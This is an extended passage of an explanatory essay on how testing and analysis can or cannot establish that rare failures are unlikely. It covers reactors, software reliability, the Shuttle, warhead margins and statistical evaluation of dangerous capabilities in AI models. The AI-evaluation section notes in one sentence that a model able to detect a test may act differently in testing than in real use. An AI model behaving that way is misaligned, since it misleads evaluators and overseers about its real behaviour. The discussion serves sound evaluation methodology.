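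Weinberg's second example is a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate its probability by listing the sequences of component failures that could cause it and combining the components' failure rates. Weinberg distrusted the results, which might be as low as 1 in 10 million per reactor per year, partly because nobody could prove that the list was complete. Checking such a figure directly would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to see, on average, one accident. A few thousand reactor-years without an accident are very weak evidence about a rate that low.

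Enough time and money would answer both questions. Weinberg also applied his term to predictions of an individual's behaviour, which he thought too variable for science, and to value judgements about which research is most worthwhile. A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science inherently cannot answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. A better instrument or a cheaper experiment might answer a question that is only out of reach for now, so an assessor who calls a question "trans-scientific" should say whether she means that no observation would help or only that nobody can afford the observation today.

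### Fitch's proof that some truths are unknowable

In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a proof that some truths cannot be known, even in principle, unless every truth is actually known by somebody at some time. This is a problem for the view, which Peirce's confidence in inquiry can suggest, that every truth is knowable.

$Kp$ means "someone, at some time, knows that $p$". The proof assumes that nobody can know something false, and that anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them.

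1. Suppose that every truth is knowable, and that $q$ is a truth that nobody ever knows.
2. Then the combined statement "$q$, and nobody ever knows $q$" is true. In symbols, it is $q \land \neg Kq$.
3. Since every truth is knowable, someone could know this combined statement.
4. But anyone who knew it would know its first half, so $Kq$ would be true. They would also know its second half, which would then have to be true as well, so $Kq$ would be false.
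5. That is a contradiction, so nobody could know the combined statement, which conflicts with step 3.
6. So if every truth is knowable, there is no truth that nobody ever knows.

People will surely never know every truth, so it seems to follow that some truths are unknowable. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by using a weaker logic, in which showing that $q$ cannot stay unknown forever does not prove that someone knows it. Others say that only simpler truths are knowable, and exclude statements like the one in step 2.

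The proof is much less useful to an assessor than it may sound. Suppose that one of the explosive bolts has fourteen scratches and burns up before anyone looks at it. "The bolt had fourteen scratches, and nobody ever knows that it did" is a truth that nobody could know, because counting the scratches would make its second half false, but anyone could have counted them. The proof leaves $q$ as knowable as before, and it does not depend on cost, decay or instruments. It shows that not every truth can be known, but it gives an assessor no reason to think that the answer to her own question is one of the exceptions.

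### When finding nothing counts as evidence

A search that finds nothing is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the search would have found something if the claim were true. In one of Cleland's examples, geologists were looking for the crater of an asteroid that they believed had struck at the end of the dinosaurs' time. They agreed that failing to find it would not count heavily against the impact, because the Earth's geology might have destroyed the crater, especially if the asteroid had landed in deep ocean. They eventually found a crater of the right age in Mexico.

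Finding nothing counted for more in the case of the Martian meteorite ALH84001. Some scientists thought it contained signs of ancient microbes, in particular crystals of a kind that some bacteria on Earth make. Cleland argues that if they were right, there should have been other traces just as hard to explain without life. Researchers studied ALH84001 more intensely than almost any other rock on Earth and found none, which helped keep the scientific community unconvinced.

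For a search to succeed, the event must have left a trace, the trace must have survived, and the searchers must have noticed it. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a tank did or did not overheat ten years ago. Overheating would have discoloured the paint 90 percent of the time. There is a 50 percent chance that nobody has repainted the tank since, and an inspector working in poor light would notice old discolouration 40 percent of the time. The chance that the inspection would reveal a past overheating is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 percent. If the inspector finds nothing, and would never mistake sound paint for discoloured, the probability that the tank overheated falls only from 50 percent to

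$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.82}{0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5} \approx 45\%$$

If the assessor knew that nobody had repainted the tank and that the light was good enough to show any discolouration, the same empty result would lower the probability to 9 percent.

"We found no evidence of a fault" can therefore be a strong statement or nearly worthless. NASA found no cracking in its ground tests before Artemis I, but it probably would have missed the problem at the heating rates it used. An assessor can sometimes measure how good a search is by planting what it is supposed to find. For example, she could put a known flaw into a spare bolt and see whether the X-rays show it.

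### What to report when the evidence has run out

Turner distinguishes two predictions that he had failed to separate when he wrote about dinosaurs. A *current methods* bet is that scientists will probably not answer a question using the methods they already have. A *methods neutral* bet is that they will probably not answer it even with methods not yet invented. A current methods bet about dinosaur colours would have been safe in 2005, since nobody has ever worked them out using the methods of that time, but Turner made a methods neutral bet and lost it.

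He accepts that people can sometimes make methods neutral bets. Scientists have to decide which questions are worth their time, and some are safe to abandon. Only a tiny fraction of animals become fossils, so nobody is likely to find out exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit. An assessor seldom needs to predict that a question will never be answered. If she has to finish her report this year, it is enough to say that no method now available would answer the question, and to give the date. She should make the stronger prediction only if she can explain what destroyed the information, or why no observation could bear on the question.

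She should also identify which part of the question the evidence settles and which part it leaves open. Weinberg's example is a boiling-water reactor whose safety rods all fail just as its turbine shuts down. Experts agree that without further precautions this would be a catastrophe. They disagree about whether all the rods could ever fail together, and no feasible experiment would settle the disagreement. Weinberg thought that a scientist's most important duty in such disputes is to make clear where science ends. He complained that in the bitter argument over low-level radiation neither side had been quite willing to say that the question was beyond science.

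If a fire destroyed the factory records for the explosive bolts, the assessor could report the successful firings, the clean X-rays, and that nobody had been able to check the explosive before the launch. She should also say what would reopen the inquiry, such as a surviving copy of the records or access to a neutron source. Whoever decides about the launch will have to act without an answer, but will know which evidence is missing and why.

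## Calculating what failure-free testing can show

The manufacturer of the explosive bolts fired thirty of them, and all thirty worked. To judge what this implies about the ten on the capsule, the assessor can work out how high the bolts' failure rate could be and still plausibly produce thirty successes in a row.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every bolt in the batch has the same unknown chance $q$ of failing, and that the bolts fail independently. The chance that $n$ bolts in a row all fire is then $(1-q)^n$, which gets smaller as $q$ gets larger. The assessor looks for the value of $q$ at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

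$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $q$ is small, $\ln(1-q)$ is about $-q$, so $q$ is about $3/n$. This is the *rule of three*: if $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure is about $3/n$. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

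For thirty bolts the bound is about 10 percent, or 9.5 percent without the approximation. The capsule needs all ten of its bolts to fire, and if each had a 9.5 percent chance of failing, all ten would fire only 37 percent of the time. Thirty successes therefore don't rule out a batch that would probably leave the parachute cover attached, which is why the assessor also needs the X-rays and neutron images.

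The 95 percent means that if $q$ were above the bound, a failure-free record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 percent probability that $q$ is below the bound, but that probability also depends on the assessor's prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that people commonly base decisions on either kind of confidence, although the two have radically different meanings.

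### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of trials. The most quoted requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for a single copy of the system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running at once. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also gives 3 billion hours for its strictest level.

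The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that barely met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Two NASA researchers considered a requirement ten times stricter, of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met it would fail once in 10 billion hours on average. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would expect to wait for its first failure:

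| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The testers would not learn much from one failure. Suppose they want to distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5 percent chance of rejecting the good system and a 1 percent chance of accepting the bad one. They would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

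Systems that rarely have to act are easier to test. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, and any of them could trigger a failure. If a program received only one input a day, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a single copy would fall from more than a million years to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it would be 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic because slower systems usually take longer to process each input. Even so, a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which may have to act only a few times a year, is much better suited to statistical testing than an autopilot.

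Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on how much testing someone can do. They say they never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though later writers often credited them with one. Faster computers have extended the limit, since testers can now simulate far more operation than they could in the 1990s. But the assessor then also has to trust the simulator and the software that decides whether each output was correct. If that software overlooks a certain kind of error, running more tests won't reveal it.

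### Predicting the future from a clean record

A passenger cares less about an upper bound than about whether the system will keep working. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated this for an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats every value as equally plausible. If the system has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $t$ hours is

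$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t} \; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0} \, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

Here $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the chance of running for the next $t$ hours without failing at a given failure rate $\lambda$, and $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$ is the weight the observer gives to that rate after seeing the clean record. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, a 10 percent chance of running for another 9,000, and about a 0.1 percent chance of running for another million.

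Most assessors start with some view of a system, but a short test adds little to a favourable one. Suppose an assessor wants at least an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, she has to put the chance at 46 percent before the test, and a failure-free test raises it to 50 percent.

Daniels and Tudor object to giving software a failure rate at all. A program that receives the same inputs in the same state always does the same thing, so its behavior isn't random. They imagine a program that cannot handle February 29. If it started running on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of February 28, 2020, and would fail the next day. Defenders of the statistics answer that programs meet the inputs that make them fail at random times. That is a fair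 answer for inputs that arrive haphazardly, but not for a date on the calendar. The objection doesn't support claims of very low failure rates, though, because it shows that a failure-free record can be even weaker evidence than the formulas suggest.

### Removing faults and writing several versions

Developers usually fix the faults that testing reveals, so failures become rarer as testing goes on. *Reliability-growth models* extrapolate from this trend to estimate the program's current and future reliability.

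Butler and Finelli fitted one such model to data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failing on a given input was 98 percent after testers removed one bug and 0.08 percent after they removed six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the ten-hour mission requirement once they had removed 23. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years on average. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

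Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first in testing, so later repairs improve a program less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in data from a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault. An assessor who wants a cautious figure should therefore count only the testing done since the last change.

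Engineers have also tried having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, at least two of them will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. If the system runs once a second, the chance that wrong answers win a vote in any given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that without the assumption of independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

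In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions, all written to the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 percent confidence level.

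One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 7 percent of those and never on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.07 percent of all inputs, as in the experiment. Any two versions both fail on 0.01 × 0.07², or about 5 in 100,000 inputs, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A vote among three versions gives a wrong answer on about 0.014 percent of inputs, so it is only five times as reliable as a single version.

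Daniels and Tudor report that Les Hatton analysed data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and found that voting among three versions of a program made failures five to nine times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been nearly 500-fold. Writing several versions may therefore be worth the cost, but the improvement is far too small to turn three ordinary programs into a system that fails only once in a billion hours.

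Testers can't support the claim by showing that a particular set of versions fails independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure.

### Confidence that there is no fault

The calculations so far assume the system has a failure rate above zero. But a simple program may contain no faults, in which case it will never fail. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, use this possibility to connect confidence in a design with predictions about its use. They divide a system's life into *demands*, separate occasions on which it has to work, such as flights.

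Let $p$ be the assessor's confidence that the system has no fault, and $q$ the chance that it fails on each demand if it does have one. The system can survive $n$ demands because it has no fault, or because it has one that never causes a failure in that time. Adding the two probabilities gives

$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ demands}) = p + (1-p)(1-q)^n$$

"Fault" here can be limited to faults that could cause the kind of failure the assessor is worried about. If that failure is a crash, a flight computer that sometimes displays the wrong font could still count as fault-free.

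Bertolino and Strigini give the example of an airliner type with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. The chance that a flight-critical system never fails in that time is:

| Failure chance per flight, if faulty | Certainly faulty ($p = 0$) | 90% confidence in no fault ($p = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 70% | 97% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3% | 90.3% |
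| 1 in 100,000 | almost 0 | 90% |

By the rule of three, it would take 30 million flights without a failure to show that the chance of failure per flight is below 1 in 10 million. A system with exactly that chance of failure would still have a 30 percent chance of failing at some point in the fleet's life. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the system has no fault can predict at least a 90 percent chance that it will survive any number of flights. She has to base that confidence on the design and how the developers checked it, usually through a safety case. Bertolino and Strigini think such confidence is plausible for a program that only compares a sensor reading with a threshold, but not for a word processor.

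Aviation regulators approve software based on how its developers wrote and checked it, without requiring a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini criticised this practice for accepting good procedure in place of proof of a low failure rate. Rushby thinks the formula explains why the practice works, since good procedure is evidence that the software has no faults. He knows of no other credible scientific explanation.

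But $p$ is not enough on its own. A regulator who approves ten aircraft types with 90 percent confidence in each should expect one of them to have a fault, and it might be serious. The first version of the Space Shuttle's software had a fault that caused an error in more than 1 percent of start-ups. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it.

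### The worst case after a clean record

A clean record makes a bad fault less likely, but an assessor normally has to choose a prior for $q$ to calculate how much less likely. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids this choice by using whichever prior gives the most pessimistic prediction. This is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor specifies only the few beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

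Suppose the system has survived $r$ demands. The chance that it will survive $m$ more is

$$\frac{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{r+m}}{p + (1-p)(1-q)^{r}}$$

The prediction is worst at an intermediate value of $q$. A system with a very high $q$ would probably have failed already, and one with a very low $q$ would probably survive the future demands too. With $p = 0.9$ and a future ten times as long as the record, the worst value gives a faulty system a 78 percent chance of surviving the record and then only an 8 percent chance of surviving the future demands. Even at that value, the formula gives a 92.7 percent chance that the system will not fail on those future demands.

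The same calculation for other lengths of future use shows how much the 90 percent confidence adds, compared with the observer who started with no view:

| Future use, compared with the clean record | Starting with no view | Worst case with $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| As long | 50% | 97.4% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | 92.7% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | 90.5% |

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for an assessor who is 95 percent confident that a system has no critical faults. If the system then runs for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for about ten times as many more without failing is at least 96 percent.

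A manufacturer can use this to introduce a system in stages. At first, the regulator needs assurance only about the first few aircraft over their first few months. If those aircraft operate without failure, their record is evidence for running a larger fleet for longer. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping". The approach exposes few people at a time, but the earliest users still accept a larger risk than later ones.

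That early risk can be much larger than the official figure. In a talk in June 2025, Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, argued that even the best analysis leaves "inevitable doubt" about its own conclusion. Suppose that 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, as their makers claim, but that the other 10 percent have one on 1 flight in 100. For a passenger who doesn't know which kind of model she is boarding, the risk could be as high as

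$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. Improving the claim to 1 in a billion would leave the risk at about 1 in 1,000. The passenger would benefit much more from what Strigini calls a backup claim, a separate reason to think the risk is moderate even if the main claim fails. If the makers could show that a model that failed to meet the main claim would have an accident on no more than 1 flight in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

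Accident-free operation also lowers the estimated risk, but slowly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 80 percent confident that a system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. Allowing for her 20 percent doubt, she has to see 1,000 demands without an accident before she can put the risk on the next one as low as 1 in 10,000. By the same reasoning, 10,000 accident-free demands would bring it to about 2 in 100,000, and no number of them would bring it below the 1 in 100,000 originally claimed. The confidence percentages are the weak point of such calculations, since nobody has good figures for how often approved safety claims turn out to be false. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators start collecting those figures.

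### Showing that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

The same arithmetic applies when AI developers say that a model cannot do something dangerous. One successful attempt shows that it can, but no number of failed attempts rules out success on the next. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a statistical test. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, such as 1 in 1,000 attempts, and tests whether the results justify concluding that the model's true rate is lower.

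If the model never succeeds, the evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for this threshold, by the rule of three. If it succeeds once, the evaluator needs about 4,700. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that a version of Wald's sequential test gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

Testing for several capabilities requires more attempts for each one. If an evaluator checks for 20 capabilities and accepts a 5 percent chance of error on each, she is quite likely to clear a model that has all 20 wrongly on at least one. The Bonferroni correction, one of several in the paper, divides the 5 percent equally among the 20, so each capability needs about 6,000 clean attempts instead of 3,000. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few attempts to support the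 accompanying policy claims.

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose she is comparing two possibilities, that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate and that it gives them half as often. The number of prompts she needs, all without a harmful answer, depends on the rate and on how much she wants to reduce the odds of the higher one:

| Higher rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
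|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

An evaluator who starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the last column. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for harms that occur once in 100 answers but far too few for harms that occur once in 10,000. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds for rates below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur concludes that developers should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

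Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, for example when the evaluator uses 520 prompts and the higher rate is 1 in 100. At that rate the evaluator should expect about five harmful answers, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate, and finding none is stronger evidence for it.

These numbers assume independent prompts, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If 520 prompts come in families of ten and the answers within a family are slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), they provide about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts. A very long clean run may mean only that the tests repeat one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be correlated, additional clean results can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence, unless she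 thinks the system might have no faults at all.

A more skilful test can achieve what a larger one cannot. Kaur imagines a team that adapts its attacks as it goes and would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them when the higher rate is 1 in 1,000. If the team would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. The evaluator can estimate the team's success rate by having it attack a model known to have the capability, much as she might plant a flaw in a spare bolt to check the X-rays. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports that rate.

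### When tests do not match real use

All the figures calculated from test records depend on the tests being a fair sample of the *operational profile*, the mix of inputs and conditions in real use. If the tests have the wrong mix, a clean record may put no limit on the real failure rate. Suppose a system always fails on a certain kind of input, which makes up one in a million tests but half of real use. It would almost certainly pass 3,000 tests, and the rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.1 percent, but it would fail half the time in use. Running more tests with the same mix would take a very long time to reveal the problem.

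The first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996 because its guidance software, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4, could not handle values produced by the new rocket's different flight path. The software had worked on Ariane 4, so the case also shows that a change of use can undermine confidence that a system has no faults. An assessor who relies on $p$ therefore has to check that the analysis behind it covered the new conditions.

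AI benchmarks are not a fair sample of ordinary use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 questions from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. But the benchmarks are meant to imitate real attacks, and nobody has published a large collection of those to compare them with, so the finding doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Even if the prompts are perfectly realistic, a model that can detect a test may act differently in testing than in ordinary use.

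An assessor who knows how much the mix of inputs in use differs from the mix in the tests can adjust for it. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the real failure rate is at most ten times the rate under test, so she can multiply the bound by ten. She can also count a record from a different setting as partial evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car moves to a new area, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car will be at least as safe there as in the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, her confidence in the car is 84.4 percent if she ignores its earlier record. Counting 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to about 89.9 percent, and counting more would make little difference.

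## Inferring the safety of a whole system from parts, models and margins

When nobody can run a whole system enough times to measure how often it fails, engineers may still be able to test its parts. For example, a manufacturer can open and close a valve thousands of times in a week, even though nobody will put a nuclear reactor through thousands of emergencies. To infer the safety of the whole system from these tests, engineers need a model of how the parts work together, and a mistake in that model can matter more than any error in the tests.

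### Fault trees and common causes

A *fault tree* starts with the failure that engineers want to prevent and works backwards to the events that could cause it. Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling channels, either of which can cool it alone. The failure at the top of the tree, "no cooling", happens only if both channels fail, so the engineers join the channels with an AND gate and multiply their chances of failing. A channel fails if its pump does not start or its valve sticks, so the engineers join those events with an OR gate and, if the chances are small, add them. If the pump fails on 6 demands in 10,000 and the valve on 4, the channel fails on about 1 in 1,000.

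Two independent channels would then fail together on one demand in a million. But some events can disable both, such as a flood, a fire in a shared cable duct, or a technician who makes the same mistake on both pumps. If these common-cause failures make up 5 percent of each channel's failures, the chance of losing both channels is

$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} + \left(\frac{0.95}{1{,}000}\right)^2 \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

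The system is therefore about 50 times more likely to fail than if the channels were independent. Nearly all of the risk comes from the common causes, so adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would hardly help. The system would still fail about once in 20,000 demands, whereas three independent channels would fail together once in a billion. Moving the cables into separate ducts might reduce the risk much more.

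The result also depends heavily on the 5 percent figure. At 1 percent, the channels would fail together about once in 90,000 demands, and at 10 percent about once in 10,000. Engineers can test pumps and valves in large numbers, but they have few records of floods and repeated mistakes, so the share of failures with a common cause is often the least certain number in the calculation.

### The Reactor Safety Study

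The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen, combined fault trees with *event trees*, which run forwards from a mishap. An event tree might begin with a broken pipe and branch according to whether the emergency cooling works, then again according to whether the containment building holds. Fault trees supply the chance of failure at each branch. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the probability of that sequence.

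A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the commission in 1978. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues approved of the method but could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. They concluded, however, that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

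A contractor, Science Applications, compared the Lewis review with earlier ones by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. According to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so the industry's side agreed with Lewis about the uncertainty. But it thought the study had probably overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of 4.

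The study's total was therefore a poor basis for saying that reactors were safe enough, but its method was still useful for finding what to fix. In 2000 an advisory committee to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that a few of the thousands of possible accident sequences account for most of the risk. It cited the significant decline in common-cause failures as an example of what engineers had achieved by concentrating on them. A fault tree can show that a shared cable duct matters more than a third pump even if every probability in it is several times too low. But it omits any sequence that nobody thought to include, which was one of Weinberg's reasons for distrusting such figures.

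### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

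NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two Shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39 percent at the engineers' rate.

Feynman also criticised how managers reasoned about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of one radius, so managers claimed a safety factor of three. But the rings were not designed to erode at all. If an ordinary load cracks a bridge's beam a third of the way through, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, even if it is still standing. The erosion was evidence of a process nobody understood, so nobody could predict how deep it would go on the next flight.

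### Margins and uncertainties

The managers had treated the remaining two-thirds of the ring as a *margin*, the distance between where a system is expected to operate and where it fails. A margin is useful only if engineers also know how far the system might stray from that expected point. The American weapons laboratories built a method on this idea, *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU), to judge warheads without explosive testing, which stopped in 1992.

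In 2004 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to review the method. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) explains it using the spark in a petrol engine. A somewhat weaker spark makes almost no difference to the energy the burning fuel releases, but if the spark gets too weak, the fuel does not ignite. The paper calls this sudden drop in energy a *cliff*. It calls ignition a *gate*, because all that matters is whether the engine gets through it.

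Cliffs defeat the usual way of estimating the effect of an error. If the output $R$ depends on an input $x$, engineers normally multiply the error in $x$ by the slope of $R$ at the operating point:

$$\delta R \approx \frac{dR}{dx}\,\delta x$$

With a strong spark the slope is almost zero, so by this formula a weaker spark would never matter much. An engineer who relied on it would get no warning before the engine stopped. She has to find the spark strength at which the engine stops and measure how far the current spark is above it.

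In outline, the laboratories do this as follows:

1. They list the events that have to happen for the system to work, in order. For an engine, these include the opening of the valves, the spark and the ignition of the fuel.
2. For each event, they identify the quantities that decide whether it succeeds, and the threshold that each quantity has to reach.
3. They estimate the expected value of each quantity and its uncertainty. For warheads they use simulations, records of past explosive tests, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and expert judgement.
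4. They compare the margin with the uncertainty. If the margin is too small, they can enlarge it by changing the system or do experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

Suppose that a spark has an expected energy of 100, that the fuel fails to ignite below 70, and that the uncertainty $U$ is 10. JASON defines the margin $M$ as what remains after subtracting the uncertainty:

$$M = 100 - 10 - 70 = 20, \qquad \frac{M}{U} = 2$$

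How reassuring a ratio of 2 is depends on how the energy varies around 100:

| Variation in the spark's energy | Chance that it falls below 70 |
|---|---|
| Never more than 10 | 0 |
| Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10 | 0.13% |
| Lorentzian, with a scale of 10 | 10% |

With a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, the engine has about a 99.9 percent chance of firing. The Lorentzian also has a single central peak, but its much longer tails make extreme values much more common, so the chance of firing is only about 90 percent. To raise that to 99.9 percent, an engineer would have to increase the expected energy from 100 to about 3,250.

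JASON explains a long tail in everyday terms by saying that something may be "broken". The strength of sparks from ignition systems in good condition might follow a Gaussian closely, but a badly fouled plug may produce hardly any spark. Measuring more systems in good condition would not show how often plugs are fouled. The laboratories have too little data on the nuclear components of warheads to measure such tails, so they have to estimate them from simulations and expert judgement.

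Other people define the margin without subtracting the uncertainty. In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, written for Sandia, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) define it for an electrical system as the voltage delivered minus the minimum voltage required. By that definition the spark's margin is 30 and its ratio is 3. A ratio just above 1 then means the same as a ratio just above 0 by JASON's definition, so readers need to check which definition the writer used. Pilch, Trucano and Helton also warn against using the method mechanically to produce ratios, because a ratio hides the judgements that went into it.

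### What the National Research Council found

In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the method for Congress. Its committee judged the method sound and valuable, but found that the laboratories had not finished identifying the gates and their margins. They had not even agreed whether "uncertainty" meant one standard deviation or two. In the spark example, using two standard deviations instead of one would reduce the ratio for the same engine from 2 to 0.5 by JASON's definition, or from 3 to 1.5 by the other definition.

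The threshold can be uncertain too. If its value of 70 has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 10, independent of the variation in the spark, the chance of firing falls from 99.9 to 98.3 percent.

The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* gives an example of two situations that a single percentage would not distinguish. Suppose loose manufacturing makes one type of device vary, so that only 90 percent of them work. Devices of another type are all alike, but their designers are unsure about a property of the material. They are 90 percent confident that every device works and think there is a 10 percent chance that none does. Using two of the variable devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. Using more of the identical devices leaves that chance at 90 percent.

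If the devices are identical, one successful test shows that all of them work, at least under the conditions of the test, but if they vary, it reveals almost nothing about the next one.

The chances of passing each gate are also hard to combine into a probability that the whole system will work. If an engine had to pass twenty independent gates, each with the 99.87 percent chance of success from the Gaussian example, it would run 97 percent of the time. But the gates may not be independent, because one weak battery could affect several at once, just as one flood could disable both cooling channels. Eardley and colleagues describe an informal NNSA review which found that the laboratories had not shown, even in principle, how to calculate the overall probability that a type of weapon would perform as designed.

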